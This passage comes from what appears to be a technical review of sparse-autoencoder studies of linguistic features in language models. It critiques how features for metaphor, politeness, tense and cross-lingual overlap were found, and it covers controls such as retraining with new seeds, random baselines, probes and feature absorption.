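| Adversativity | Everyone but Tom left. | He studied for months. He failed. |
| Progression | Six is an even number. | It rained; it poured. |
| Discourse markers | She sings well. | Look, we have to go. |
| Politeness | It is hard to please everyone. | I'd be grateful for a hand. |

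Adversativity has the best published control. In LinguaLens, its feature was active on 76 of 80 contrast sentences and on none of the sequential, causal, parallel and conditional sentences. Those constructions often have their own connectives, such as "then", "because" and "if", so the feature probably doesn't detect connectives in general. It could still detect only "but". LinguaLens asked its writers to cover the common markers of each phenomenon, and if the 80 sentences also use "however" and "although", "but" alone can't explain 76 activations. The feature would then respond to a group of words with a similar meaning, which is most of what a linguist would require of a feature for connectives.

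The simile feature is much more active on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars" than in "He looks like his father", so it probably responds to context as well as to the word. Ma and colleagues allow for features that respond jointly to a cue word and the behavior it accompanies, since their tests don't rule them out. But the model has not yet received "stars" or "his father" when it processes "like", so the difference must come from "Her eyes sparkled" and "He looks". The activation on "like" must be identical in "She eats like a bird" and "She eats like her mother", although only the first is a simile, so at that word the feature can indicate only that a simile is likely.

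### Politeness in the last layer

The politeness feature that Jing and colleagues strengthened is in layer 31, the last one. After this layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores. Let d be the feature's decoder column and w the output weights for one token, such as "please". If the SAE works on the layer's output, as is usual, then raising the feature from its current value f to 10 changes that token's score, before the rescaling, by

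change = (10 − f) × (w · d)

The product w · d is the same in every text, so strengthening the layer-31 feature promotes the same tokens at every point. A feature in layer 15 can have different effects in a request and a greeting, because 16 more layers combine it with the context. The layer-31 feature can influence phrasing only indirectly, when the model writes "please" and then continues in the same tone.

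Politeness had the largest intervention effect in the study, but this may only mean that adding polite words makes a text more polite. The sample output "Can I please have your email address?" fits that explanation. Multiplying d by each token's output weights, as Arad and colleagues did with their features, would show which words the feature promotes. If it mostly promotes words like "please" and "kindly", earlier layers must still determine when politeness is appropriate, and the four politeness features at layer 26 would be the better place to look for how they do so.

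### Metaphor

If both halves of the score use the same activation threshold, an FRC of 81.6% means that the metaphor feature's activation rate is about 69 percentage points higher on metaphors than on controls. For example, it might be active on 69% of the metaphors and none of the controls.

Unlike causality, metaphor has no usual cue word, so a feature that detects a single word would score badly. In this respect, metaphor's score, the lowest of the seven, may be better evidence than the perfect one. But metaphors often have no minimal pair, so the controls can differ from them in other ways. A feature that responds to literary vocabulary, or to abstract nouns followed by concrete ones ("Time is a thief"), could also score fairly well.

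Complex processing is only one possible reason for the lower score. Several features may each cover only some metaphors. Some of the controls may also be metaphorical. When *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to write literal paraphrases of metaphorical sentences, a manual check found metaphors in the paraphrases too. "Prices fell", for example, is a metaphor that few people notice. If o1 wrote controls like that for SAELing, a good metaphor feature would be active on them and score lower as a result.

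*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for distinctive processing of metaphor, without using an SAE. It tracked how activations changed across layers for sentences such as "The lawyer is a shark". Its measure, conditional scale entropy, is high when the changes are spread over many scales, from jumps between neighboring layers to slow drifts across the whole model. In five models, it was higher for metaphorical sentences than for literal ones. Literal sentences that differed in grammatical or semantic complexity showed no such increase, and a comparison of sentences with matched meanings linked the effect to the figurative wording.

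In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) looked for the part of an activation that a model uses to tell metaphors from literal statements. They asked seven instruction-tuned models, including the 8B Llama 3.1, to label sentences such as "The welcome is warm" as literal or metaphoric. The adjective appears in both kinds of sentence ("warm coffee" is literal), so it can't be a cue.

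They first copied activations between a literal and a metaphorical sentence to see which tokens mattered. Apart from the words that differed and the last token of the prompt, the most influential token was the full stop at the end of the sentence. There they trained a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, so that exchanging this part of the activation would switch the model's answer:

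new activation = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

The first subtraction removes h's component along those directions, and the last term adds μ, the average value from sentences of the other kind. In the 8B Llama model, replacing the values along 16 directions at layer 11 changed the answer as intended in 79.3% of held-out cases. The SAELing metaphor feature is one direction at layer 26.

The results for the two layers don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues looked for the place where changing the full stop most affects a later answer. By layer 26, few layers are left to pass that change on to the last token. The 16 directions suggest that one SAE feature is a narrow summary of the distinction. The subjects of the sentences are a possible confound, because welcomes, wits and defeats are abstract, while coffee, skin and lamps are concrete. Some of the 16 directions may therefore represent abstract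 nouns. Sentences like "The welcome was brief" and "The town is sleepy" would test this, and Li and colleagues use the second as an example in their prompt.

### The apple and the sun

Jing and colleagues use the term "deep semantics" for meaning that goes beyond dictionary definitions and surface syntax. They illustrate it with two sentences and compare features at layers 6 and 15.

Jing and colleagues compare feature activations at layers 6 and 15 on two sentences. The first contains a pronoun that has more than one possible referent and refers to an apple. At layer 6, the features for the possible referents are inactive on the pronoun. At layer 15, the apple feature is active on it. The second sentence is a metaphor that uses fire (the vehicle) to mean the sun (the tenor), which it never names. At layer 6, the fire feature is active and the sun feature is not. At layer 15, the fire feature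 is weaker and the sun feature is active. The researchers conclude that the model resolves the pronoun and maps the vehicle onto the tenor as computation moves to deeper layers.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for either result. So few features are active on each token that the apple feature, for example, would rarely be active on a randomly chosen word. But attention constantly copies information from earlier words to later ones, and the apple feature might be active on many words after "apple". A fair test would need two sentences:

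- Tom picked up the apple and the knife because he wanted to eat it.
- Tom picked up the apple and the knife because he wanted to sharpen it.

The verb comes before "it", so the model has the information it needs to choose a referent. If the apple feature is active on "it" only in the first sentence, it tracks reference. If it is active in both, it indicates only that an apple was mentioned. The metaphor needs a similar control, a sentence about a literal fire with the same surrounding words, because words about the sky or the morning could activate the sun feature by themselves.

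The apple pattern could occur in only 5% of sentences and still appear in the one tested, especially since a sentence chosen as an illustration is usually one that worked. The comparison also depends on matching features by hand. Each layer has its own SAE, so the apple features at layers 6 and 15 are different units, and a pronoun could activate some other apple feature at layer 6.

The two cases are best treated as a prediction about which layers to examine. It is plausible, since Li and colleagues found metaphor in a layer between 6 and 15. Testing it with a hundred pairs like the ones about Tom, across all 32 layers, would take very little compute.

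### Four stages

Jing and colleagues also used SAE features to map which layers handle which phenomena. They recorded every feature active at each layer on 50 English sentences, some from classic texts and some written to cover many phenomena, and compared these features with the ones their search had already linked to a phenomenon. For each layer they kept the ten phenomena whose features were active most often and most strongly, then grouped the layers into four stages with ten phenomena each.

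The table counts how many of the ten phenomena carry each of the study's own level tags. Many have two tags, so the rows add up to more than ten. The genitive counts as syntax here, though one version of it also has a morphology tag.

| Layers | Description | Examples | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | past tense, plural, passive voice | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
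| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early pragmatics | relative clauses, cleft sentences, metaphor | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | tag questions, discourse markers, politeness | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | personification, metaphor, politeness | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Morphology fades after the first stage, syntax peaks in the second, pragmatics rises steadily, and semantics hardly changes. All ten phenomena in the stage called "deep semantics and rhetoric" have a pragmatics tag, but only four have a semantics tag. The counts therefore support a shift from form to use, but not a separate semantic stage at the end.

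The map also depends heavily on how Jing and colleagues built it. The ranking lists only the top phenomena at each layer, and phenomena that drop off the list can still have features there. English morphology features, for example, are far more active at layer 30 than at layer 0, so they don't disappear. A phenomenon is also more likely to make the list if the search accepted several features for it at that layer, or if it is common in the 50 sentences.

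The reduplication entry in the second stage suggests that some features are less specific than their labels. Reduplication appears only in the study's Chinese list. Chinese repeats a syllable to form words like *liàngliàng*, "shiny", from *liàng*, "bright". English rarely does this, so a reduplication feature that ranks in the top ten on English sentences is probably responding to something else. Labelling the 50 sentences by hand for every phenomenon, and checking whether each feature is active on the right ones, would show how common such cases are.

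The two versions of the study also place the same phenomena in different layers. In SAELing, the linking-verb feature is at layer 18 and the genitive feature at layer 20, while the LinguaLens map places both phenomena in layers 0 to 2. The model probably has features for both in many layers, and the layer reported depends on the method. The boundaries between stages also vary slightly, since the study's overview diagram starts the last stage at layer 16 instead of 17.

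For SAELing, Jing and colleagues compared layers by running the SAE from one layer on the activations of others. This lets them follow one feature through the model, which LinguaLens can't do because each layer's SAE has its own features. But each SAE is trained on the activations of only one layer, and TopK keeps 128 features active even when the SAE is given activations it was never trained to reconstruct. This is a minor problem between neighboring layers, which are similar, but a feature that fades over ten layers may be fading only because the SAE fits less well.

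### The older idea of a pipeline

The claim that models process language level by level is older than SAEs. Researchers who probed BERT, a 2018 model that processes a whole sentence at once, found morphology and local syntax in its lower layers and longer-range relations, such as which noun a pronoun stands for, in its higher ones. They compared this order to the sequence of steps in traditional language-processing software. Hardy and Padó summarize two later findings that complicate the comparison. Models can revise a low-level decision when later information contradicts it. Grammatical violations usually register in earlier layers than semantic ones, but violations of common sense often don't register at any intermediate layer.

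Another well-known weakness of probing is that the probe itself may have learned the property. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, avoid probes by measuring the geometry of the activations directly. For each token in a text, they calculate how closely its activation matches the direction of every other token's activation, and fit a line that predicts the lengths of those other activations from how closely they match. They call the token a repelling magnet if activations pointing the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long.

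They did this for 100 paragraphs in five models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. In early layers, function words such as "the" and "and" were overwhelmingly repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnetism and whether it is a function or content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. This is good evidence that early layers separate the two classes of word, but weaker evidence for syntactic processing, because function words are a short list that a model can recognize from the words alone.

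Liu and colleagues tested causal effects only in BERT. Replacing the strong early repelling magnets with zeros lowered its accuracy at tagging parts of speech from 91% to below 10%, while semantic tasks suffered little. Removing the late attracting magnets hurt semantic tasks much more than tagging. But the two edits remove different words as well as acting on different layers. The early edit removes mostly function words, which matter for tagging but hardly affect whether a film review is judged positive. Removing function words late and content words early would separate the effects of layer and word class.

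*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the view that syntax is encoded in earlier layers than semantics as an emerging consensus, but only partly confirms it. The LinguaLens map broadly agrees with that order if pragmatics takes the place of semantics. Older work on the pipeline mostly left out pragmatics, so its late position is one of the more original LinguaLens results, though 50 sentences is a small sample to base it on.

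### Chinese and English

Jing and colleagues compared the features of 24 phenomena that have similar forms and functions in both languages, 2 in morphology, 11 in syntax, 6 in semantics and 5 in pragmatics. For each phenomenon and layer, they calculated

overlap = (number of features in both the English and the Chinese set) / (number of features in the English set)

The overlap between the two languages was higher for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, and higher in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. The paper concludes that the model's shared knowledge of the two languages is mainly semantic and pragmatic.

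High overlap is useful evidence on the cue-word problem. English and Chinese share almost no words, so a feature that is active on both "because" and 因为 can't be detecting a single spelling. It might still respond only to the meaning of the connective, without registering whether one event caused another.

The formula is flawed because it divides by the size of the English set alone. Suppose English has 3 features for a phenomenon, Chinese has 10, and 2 are in both. The overlap is 67%. If English has 10 and Chinese has 3, with 2 still in both, the overlap is 20%. Differences between levels or layers could therefore come partly from how many features the search accepted in each language. Dividing by the number of distinct features across both sets (11 here) gives 18% in both cases.

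The LinguaLens overlap also lacks a baseline, such as the overlap between different concepts that Brinkmann and colleagues measured. Measuring the overlap for all mismatched pairs, such as English simile and Chinese passives, would show how much of the LinguaLens overlap is specific to the phenomenon.

The low overlap in morphology is based on only two phenomena, and Chinese has few word endings to compare with English ones. The plural suffix 们, for example, attaches mainly to pronouns and nouns for people, while English "-s" attaches to almost any countable noun. A model could reasonably have separate features for such different suffixes.

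The results for levels and layers also seem to conflict. Semantic and pragmatic phenomena have the most feature overlap across languages, but the layer map puts them mainly in the later layers, where overlap is lowest. Both can be true if the shared features for simile or politeness are in the first half of the model and the later ones are each specific to one language. The published averages don't show whether this is so, but a table of overlap for each combination of level and layer would.

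### Features for one language

Other researchers have found features that respond to the language of a text itself. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, so that content stayed roughly constant. They scored each feature for each language:

score = average activation in this language − average activation in the other nine

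In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. Removing a language's two highest-scoring features from the activations made Gemma 2 2B much worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages. The researchers also ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

They then tested whether these features respond only to particular words. They took sentences ending in a noun and translated only the noun into another language. Compared with the same noun alone, a French or Korean noun after a Spanish sentence activated the Spanish feature more and the feature for its own language less. The effect was stronger in deeper layers and for French, which is closer to Spanish. Since the noun is the same in both conditions, the change must come from the context. This design would also suit the linguistic phenomena, for example by putting the same "like" after different openings.

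Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched every layer of Llama 3.2 1B for such features using 15 languages and found 540 among about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This agrees with the drop in Chinese–English overlap after layer 16, which was found with a different model, SAEs and selection method. But Andrylie and colleagues considered only features active on more than 10% of the tokens in some language, so they counted features that broadly indicate a language, such as French, and not features for particular French constructions.

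Strengthening a model's language features can improve its test scores, though the reason may have little to do with language. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used three features per language in the last layer of Gemma-3-12B, changing the activation only at the end of the prompt. Average accuracy on XCOPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning in nine languages, rose from 54.5% to 65.8%.

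The arithmetic of the politeness feature applies here as well. XCOPA has two possible answers, and the model picks the one with the higher score. In the last layer, adding a fixed vector v with strength α changes the gap between the two scores by

α × (w₁ − w₂) · v

where w₁ and w₂ are the output weights for the two answer labels. Rescaling can change the size of the gap but not its sign. For a given language, every question therefore gets the same push towards the same label. Such a push can't improve the model's reasoning about any one question. It can raise accuracy only by correcting a bias towards one label, which would also explain why the unedited model scored so close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and Koehn got a similar gain at layer 6 on their validation questions (13.9 points, against 13.4 in the last layer). At that depth, 41 further layers process the change, so more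 than a correction of bias is possible.

### Where a model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied when a model selects its output language. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a different sentence. If both activations work equally well, the activation supplies a language or a general readiness to translate. If only the one from the matching sentence works, it supplies content.

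In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to switch the output to English at layer 13, and the content of the sentence began to transfer at layer 14. The choice among other languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came only around layer 24. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order at different depths. In the Llama model, the Chinese–English overlap falls after the content has become available and before the last choice of language. Jing and colleagues had the model process finished sentences rather than translate them, but it was still predicting the next word in the same language at every token, so its last layers served a similar function.

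Qian and Scherrer also asked whether SAE features could reproduce the switch to English. In Gemma, copying whole activations produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs. Removing the features for the original language, adding those for English, or doing both left the share at 0% to 5%, the same range as with no edit. So a group of features can look right to a person who checks what activates them and still lack the signal the model uses.

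They could not run this test on Llama-3.1-8B because the Llama Scope SAEs reconstructed the activation at the end of the prompt too poorly. The error was 45% to 74% as long as the activation, so its squared length was between a fifth and just over half of the activation's. Jing and colleagues used wider SAEs that keep more features active, which may reconstruct activations better. But if reconstruction gets worse in the later layers, some of the drop in Chinese–English overlap could come from the SAEs rather than the language model.

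## Whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder

An SAE feature for the past tense may exist because the language model learned to represent the past tense. But it could also come from the input, if "walked" and "walk" are different enough as tokens that any network would keep them apart. Or it could come from the SAE, which might divide the activations differently if retrained. Researchers can separate these explanations by retraining the SAE, replacing the language model with an untrained one, comparing the feature with a simpler method, and checking which other features activate on past-tense examples where it does not.

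### Training the SAE again

An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. The activations came from one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine between their directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). A feature counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder column were matched to the same partner, both with a cosine of at least 0.7.

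Only 42% of the features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

The overlap between seeds shrank when Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs wider or allowed more active features, and it was smaller for TopK SAEs than for those with the older sparsity penalty. The SAEs in the central study use TopK, are twice as wide as the one for Llama 3 8B, and keep 128 features active. Most of their features would therefore probably not reappear if the SAEs were retrained with a new seed.

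Linguistic features may be more likely than most to reappear in other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", which has a near-identical partner in the other SAE (0.97). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer more systematic evidence. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Features for phrases and syntactic roles tended to be stable, while features for fragments of words tended to be unstable. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "phrase" appeared for 32% of stable features and 4% of unstable ones, and "substring" appeared for 11% and 39%.

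The unstable features were also less important. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, with each SAE dividing it differently. An unstable feature therefore reflects something in the model, although its exact boundaries come from the SAE.

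More training data also changes the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK | Shared, older ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
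| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token. Even the smallest SAEs came close to the reference on reconstruction, so an SAE can appear fully trained by the usual measure while its individual features are still changing. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, so a new seed would probably reduce the overlap further. The best-matched pair in their examples responds to comparatives such as "more" followed by "than", which is again a linguistic category.

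For the central study, whether the search succeeds again with different SAEs matters more than whether it finds the same direction. Researchers could repeat the search with the Llama Scope SAEs and check whether the best feature for each phenomenon scores similarly on new sentences. This would require no training.

### Running the search on an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which cannot write a sentence. For 100 features from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of the feature, then used it to judge which marked tokens in new text activated that feature.

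In many settings the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap was larger in the smallest models than in the largest, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it occurred, so that two occurrences of the word "like" had unrelated embeddings. A random network scrambles the same token in much the same way each time, which is apparently enough for an SAE to find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

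Still, features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer.

This is a problem for any phenomenon with a single cue word. For causality, a "because" feature from an untrained model could get a perfect Feature Representation Confidence (FRC). The past tense is safer, provided the sentences use different verbs. A feature for the token "walked" would activate in one pair out of 50, for an FRC of 0.04. To score well, a feature has to activate on "walked", "went" and "said" alike, and random embeddings give a network no basis for grouping them. A random copy that kept the trained embeddings might partly group them, because embeddings already encode much of a word's grammar.

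An untrained model is therefore a useful baseline for each phenomenon separately. On an untrained model, Jing and colleagues' search would presumably succeed for "because" and fail for the past tense. The difference between the trained and untrained scores would indicate how much the language model contributed. Intervention tests don't need this baseline, since a model with random weights produces no text that a judge could check for politeness.

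### Making the SAE itself random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but limited how the SAE's weights could change during training. One version froze the decoder columns at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder rows. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder columns move but kept their cosine with their starting values at 0.8 or above. The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

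Soft-frozen columns are only loosely random, though. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still change these columns a lot. Fully freezing the decoder is a cleaner test, and it lowered scores for editing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In one comparison, it also lowered the explained share of the activations' variance from 85% to 58%.

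Even with a fully frozen decoder, an SAE scored 0.70 on single-feature detection, the same as a normal SAE, when both had 225 active features per token. The test compares the average activation of 73,728 features on texts with and without a concept and picks the best one, which is very close to how LinguaLens begins its search. With so many features to choose from, some will fit a concept well enough whether or not training shaped them for it.

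Unlike the result from the untrained models, this one casts doubt only on the idea that the model itself uses the selected feature as a unit. If a partly random SAE can detect simile, information about simile must be present in the activations, or at least in the words they encode.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in language, three SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while reconstructing 71% of the variance. TopK, the rule in the central study, recovered 43%. Most of the directions the SAEs missed were rare. If real models are similar, an SAE is more likely to have a feature for the plural than for inversion or personification.

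### Comparing features with a probe or a difference of means

The simplest way to find a direction for a known concept is to average the activations of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't:

w = average of h with the concept − average of h without it

To detect the concept in a new text, researchers multiply the model's activations on that text by w. To steer the model, they add a multiple of w to its activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with SAEs and others in *AxBench*, the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, using 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods that learn from labels were trained on 144 example texts per concept. The test texts included misleading cases, such as a passage that uses a related word in another sense.

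The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The scores in the table are averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
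| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without a language model | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Jing and colleagues chose their features with labelled sentences, so 0.917 is the relevant comparison, although the low detection score in the last row attracted most of the attention. That score of 0.917 is close to the score for the difference of means and almost the same as the score for word counts, which involve no language model. A classifier that counts words would be the easiest addition to the central study. If it separated the similes from their controls as well as the SAE feature does, the feature's high FRC would be weak evidence about the model.

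The difference of means steered better than SAE features, and a prompt did much better than both. The probe was an excellent detector but the worst steering method in the table, so the mismatch between detecting a concept and controlling it isn't unique to SAEs.

*Steering LLMs?* argues in reply that Wu and colleagues relied on poor descriptions of the features. It instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. It kept only the 50 strongest matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, steering then came close to the benchmark's scores for a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA (about 0.6 for Gemma 2 9B), but prompting still did better.

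This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a researcher might name, because the pipeline selects concepts to suit the features. A linguist who wants to study the genitive has a harder task because the concept is fixed in advance.

If a probe detected a phenomenon better than an SAE feature did, that would not count against the model's knowledge of the phenomenon, since the SAE may have lost information that the activations contain. The comparison tests whether SAE features are the right unit of analysis. For each LinguaLens phenomenon, researchers could calculate the difference of means on 40 pairs, compare its detection score with the feature's on the other ten, and measure the cosine between the two directions. A feature that lined up with the difference of means would be easier to trust, because the difference of means doesn't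 depend on a seed.

### When a feature splits or goes silent

The tests so far detect features that get more credit than they deserve. A feature can also score badly even when the model represents the phenomenon well.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for "l" and one for "L". This feature splitting does little harm if researchers notice it. Another SAE had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

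The model still represented the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of that feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", so the "short" feature had taken over encoding the S. They call this absorption.

The sparsity rule encourages absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of what a more general feature represents. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one feature for the word and another for the letter, or a single feature that covers both. Both options rebuild the activation equally well, but the second is sparser. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known directions. The SAE found all four exactly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together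 with another, the feature for the more general one switched off whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in wide and very sparse ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data doesn't reliably reduce it.

Plural nouns have the same structure, since "children" is always plural. Suppose a model marks plurals perfectly and a researcher scores its SAE features on 50 pairs such as "I like these books" and "I like these book". Depending on how the SAE divides the plural, the LinguaLens formulas give very different results:

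| How the SAE represents plurals | Switched on by the plural | On in both sentences | Off in both | PS | PN | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for all plurals | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A general feature, silent on 15 nouns like "children" that have their own | 35 | 0 | 15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A separate feature for plural words for people, 20 of the 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
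| The same, but also weakly active on 8 of the singular nouns | 12 | 8 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

The model is the same in all four rows and would write "the children are" every time. Absorption and splitting lower the probability of sufficiency (PS) because the feature misses examples that other features cover. The probability of necessity (PN) falls only if the narrower feature isn't specific to the plural. Absorption and splitting may therefore help explain why PS is lower than PN in the published averages.

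Absorption may also explain the weak ablation results. Setting the general plural feature to zero would have no effect on "children", where it was already inactive. Ablating three general features together, as Jing and colleagues did for simile and politeness, would not help either if the rest of the plural information is spread over dozens of single-word features.

Chanin and colleagues' method for measuring both problems would also work for plurals. They train a probe on the activations and add SAE features one at a time. If adding a second feature clearly improves on the first alone, the concept has split. They then collect the words that the probe recognises but all the split features miss, and use ablation to check whether a feature for the specific word is responsible. Their measure stops working after layer 17 of 26, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the token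 where the model gives its answer. A version for plurals would probably have a similar limit.

### What can be said for SAEs

Unlike probes and differences of means, an SAE doesn't need someone to name the concept first, so it can find a category that nobody was looking for. Wu and colleagues, who are strongly critical of SAEs, accept that this is a real difference. LinguaLens makes little use of it because its search starts from a fixed list of 145 phenomena. A better example is the feature in Pythia-70M that favours singular verbs by default, which doesn't match any established grammatical category.

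Better training may fix some of the problems. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute the many features tied to single tokens to the usual training method, which treats each token separately. They set aside a fifth of the features as "high-level" and added a term to the loss that rewards these for having similar values on neighbouring tokens of one text and different values across texts. The high-level features were better than those of ordinary SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question, and the SAE as a whole identified parts of speech about as well as an ordinary one. Their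 "semantics" is closer to topic than to anything in LinguaLens, though. A feature for politeness might last through a whole request, but simile and causality come and go within a clause, so the new term could push them into the low-level group.

Another defence uses the SAE's weights directly and needs no sentences. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's encoder row by the embedding of every token to estimate which tokens would switch the feature on. Like Arad and colleagues, they use the decoder column to list the tokens it would promote. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the central study, many features in the early layers recognise a tight cluster of input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the layers. The share of features that promote a tight cluster of output tokens rises from near zero to more than half in the last layer.

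Liu and Deng then checked the effects by ablation. They took features that their method linked to particular tokens, set each one to zero, and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no such link. The linked feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. So weights can predict what a feature does, at least for features linked to particular tokens.

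Their criterion favours clusters of near-identical words, such as "trust" and "Trust", and would probably reject a feature for "went", "said" and "walked". The encoder lists would still be informative for the central study, because its past-tense feature at layer 8 and its sound features at layers 7 and 9 are in the part of the model where these lists work best. If the top tokens for the vowel feature were phonetic symbols, that would settle most of the dispute about it.

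The most ambitious defence explains why SAEs find what they find. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models store a sentence as a set of fillers in roles. In "The actor will see the chef", the filler "actor" has the role of subject and "chef" the role of object. Each filler f and each role r has its own list of numbers, and the activation at the end of the sentence is approximately

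h ≈ W (f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b convert the result into an activation. "The chef will see the actor" has the same words but different pairs, so it gets a different activation.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of one pattern, with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models, it explained over 60% of the variance in the activation at the full stop. They then derived an SAE from the formula instead of training one, with one feature for each combination, such as "actor as subject". That feature reverses W, extracts whatever fills the subject role and compares it with "actor". Across the three language models and three sentence-embedding models, these SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average. The features were more active on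 sentences with their combination than on sentences without it 95% to 100% of the time. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the figure was 73% to 98%.

If the account is right, an SAE feature for "actor as subject" belongs to the model, but as one product of a more general system. The grammar would be in the role, which all the subject features share, and no single feature would stand for "subject". Splitting would then be the normal result of applying an SAE to such a system. A search like LinguaLens, which looks for one feature per phenomenon, would suit words and constructions with fixed markers better than sentence structure. The evidence so far comes from very simple sentences whose roles Zhang and McCoy supplied themselves, and we don't yet know whether the formula extends to relative clauses or questions.

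### Where this leaves the central study

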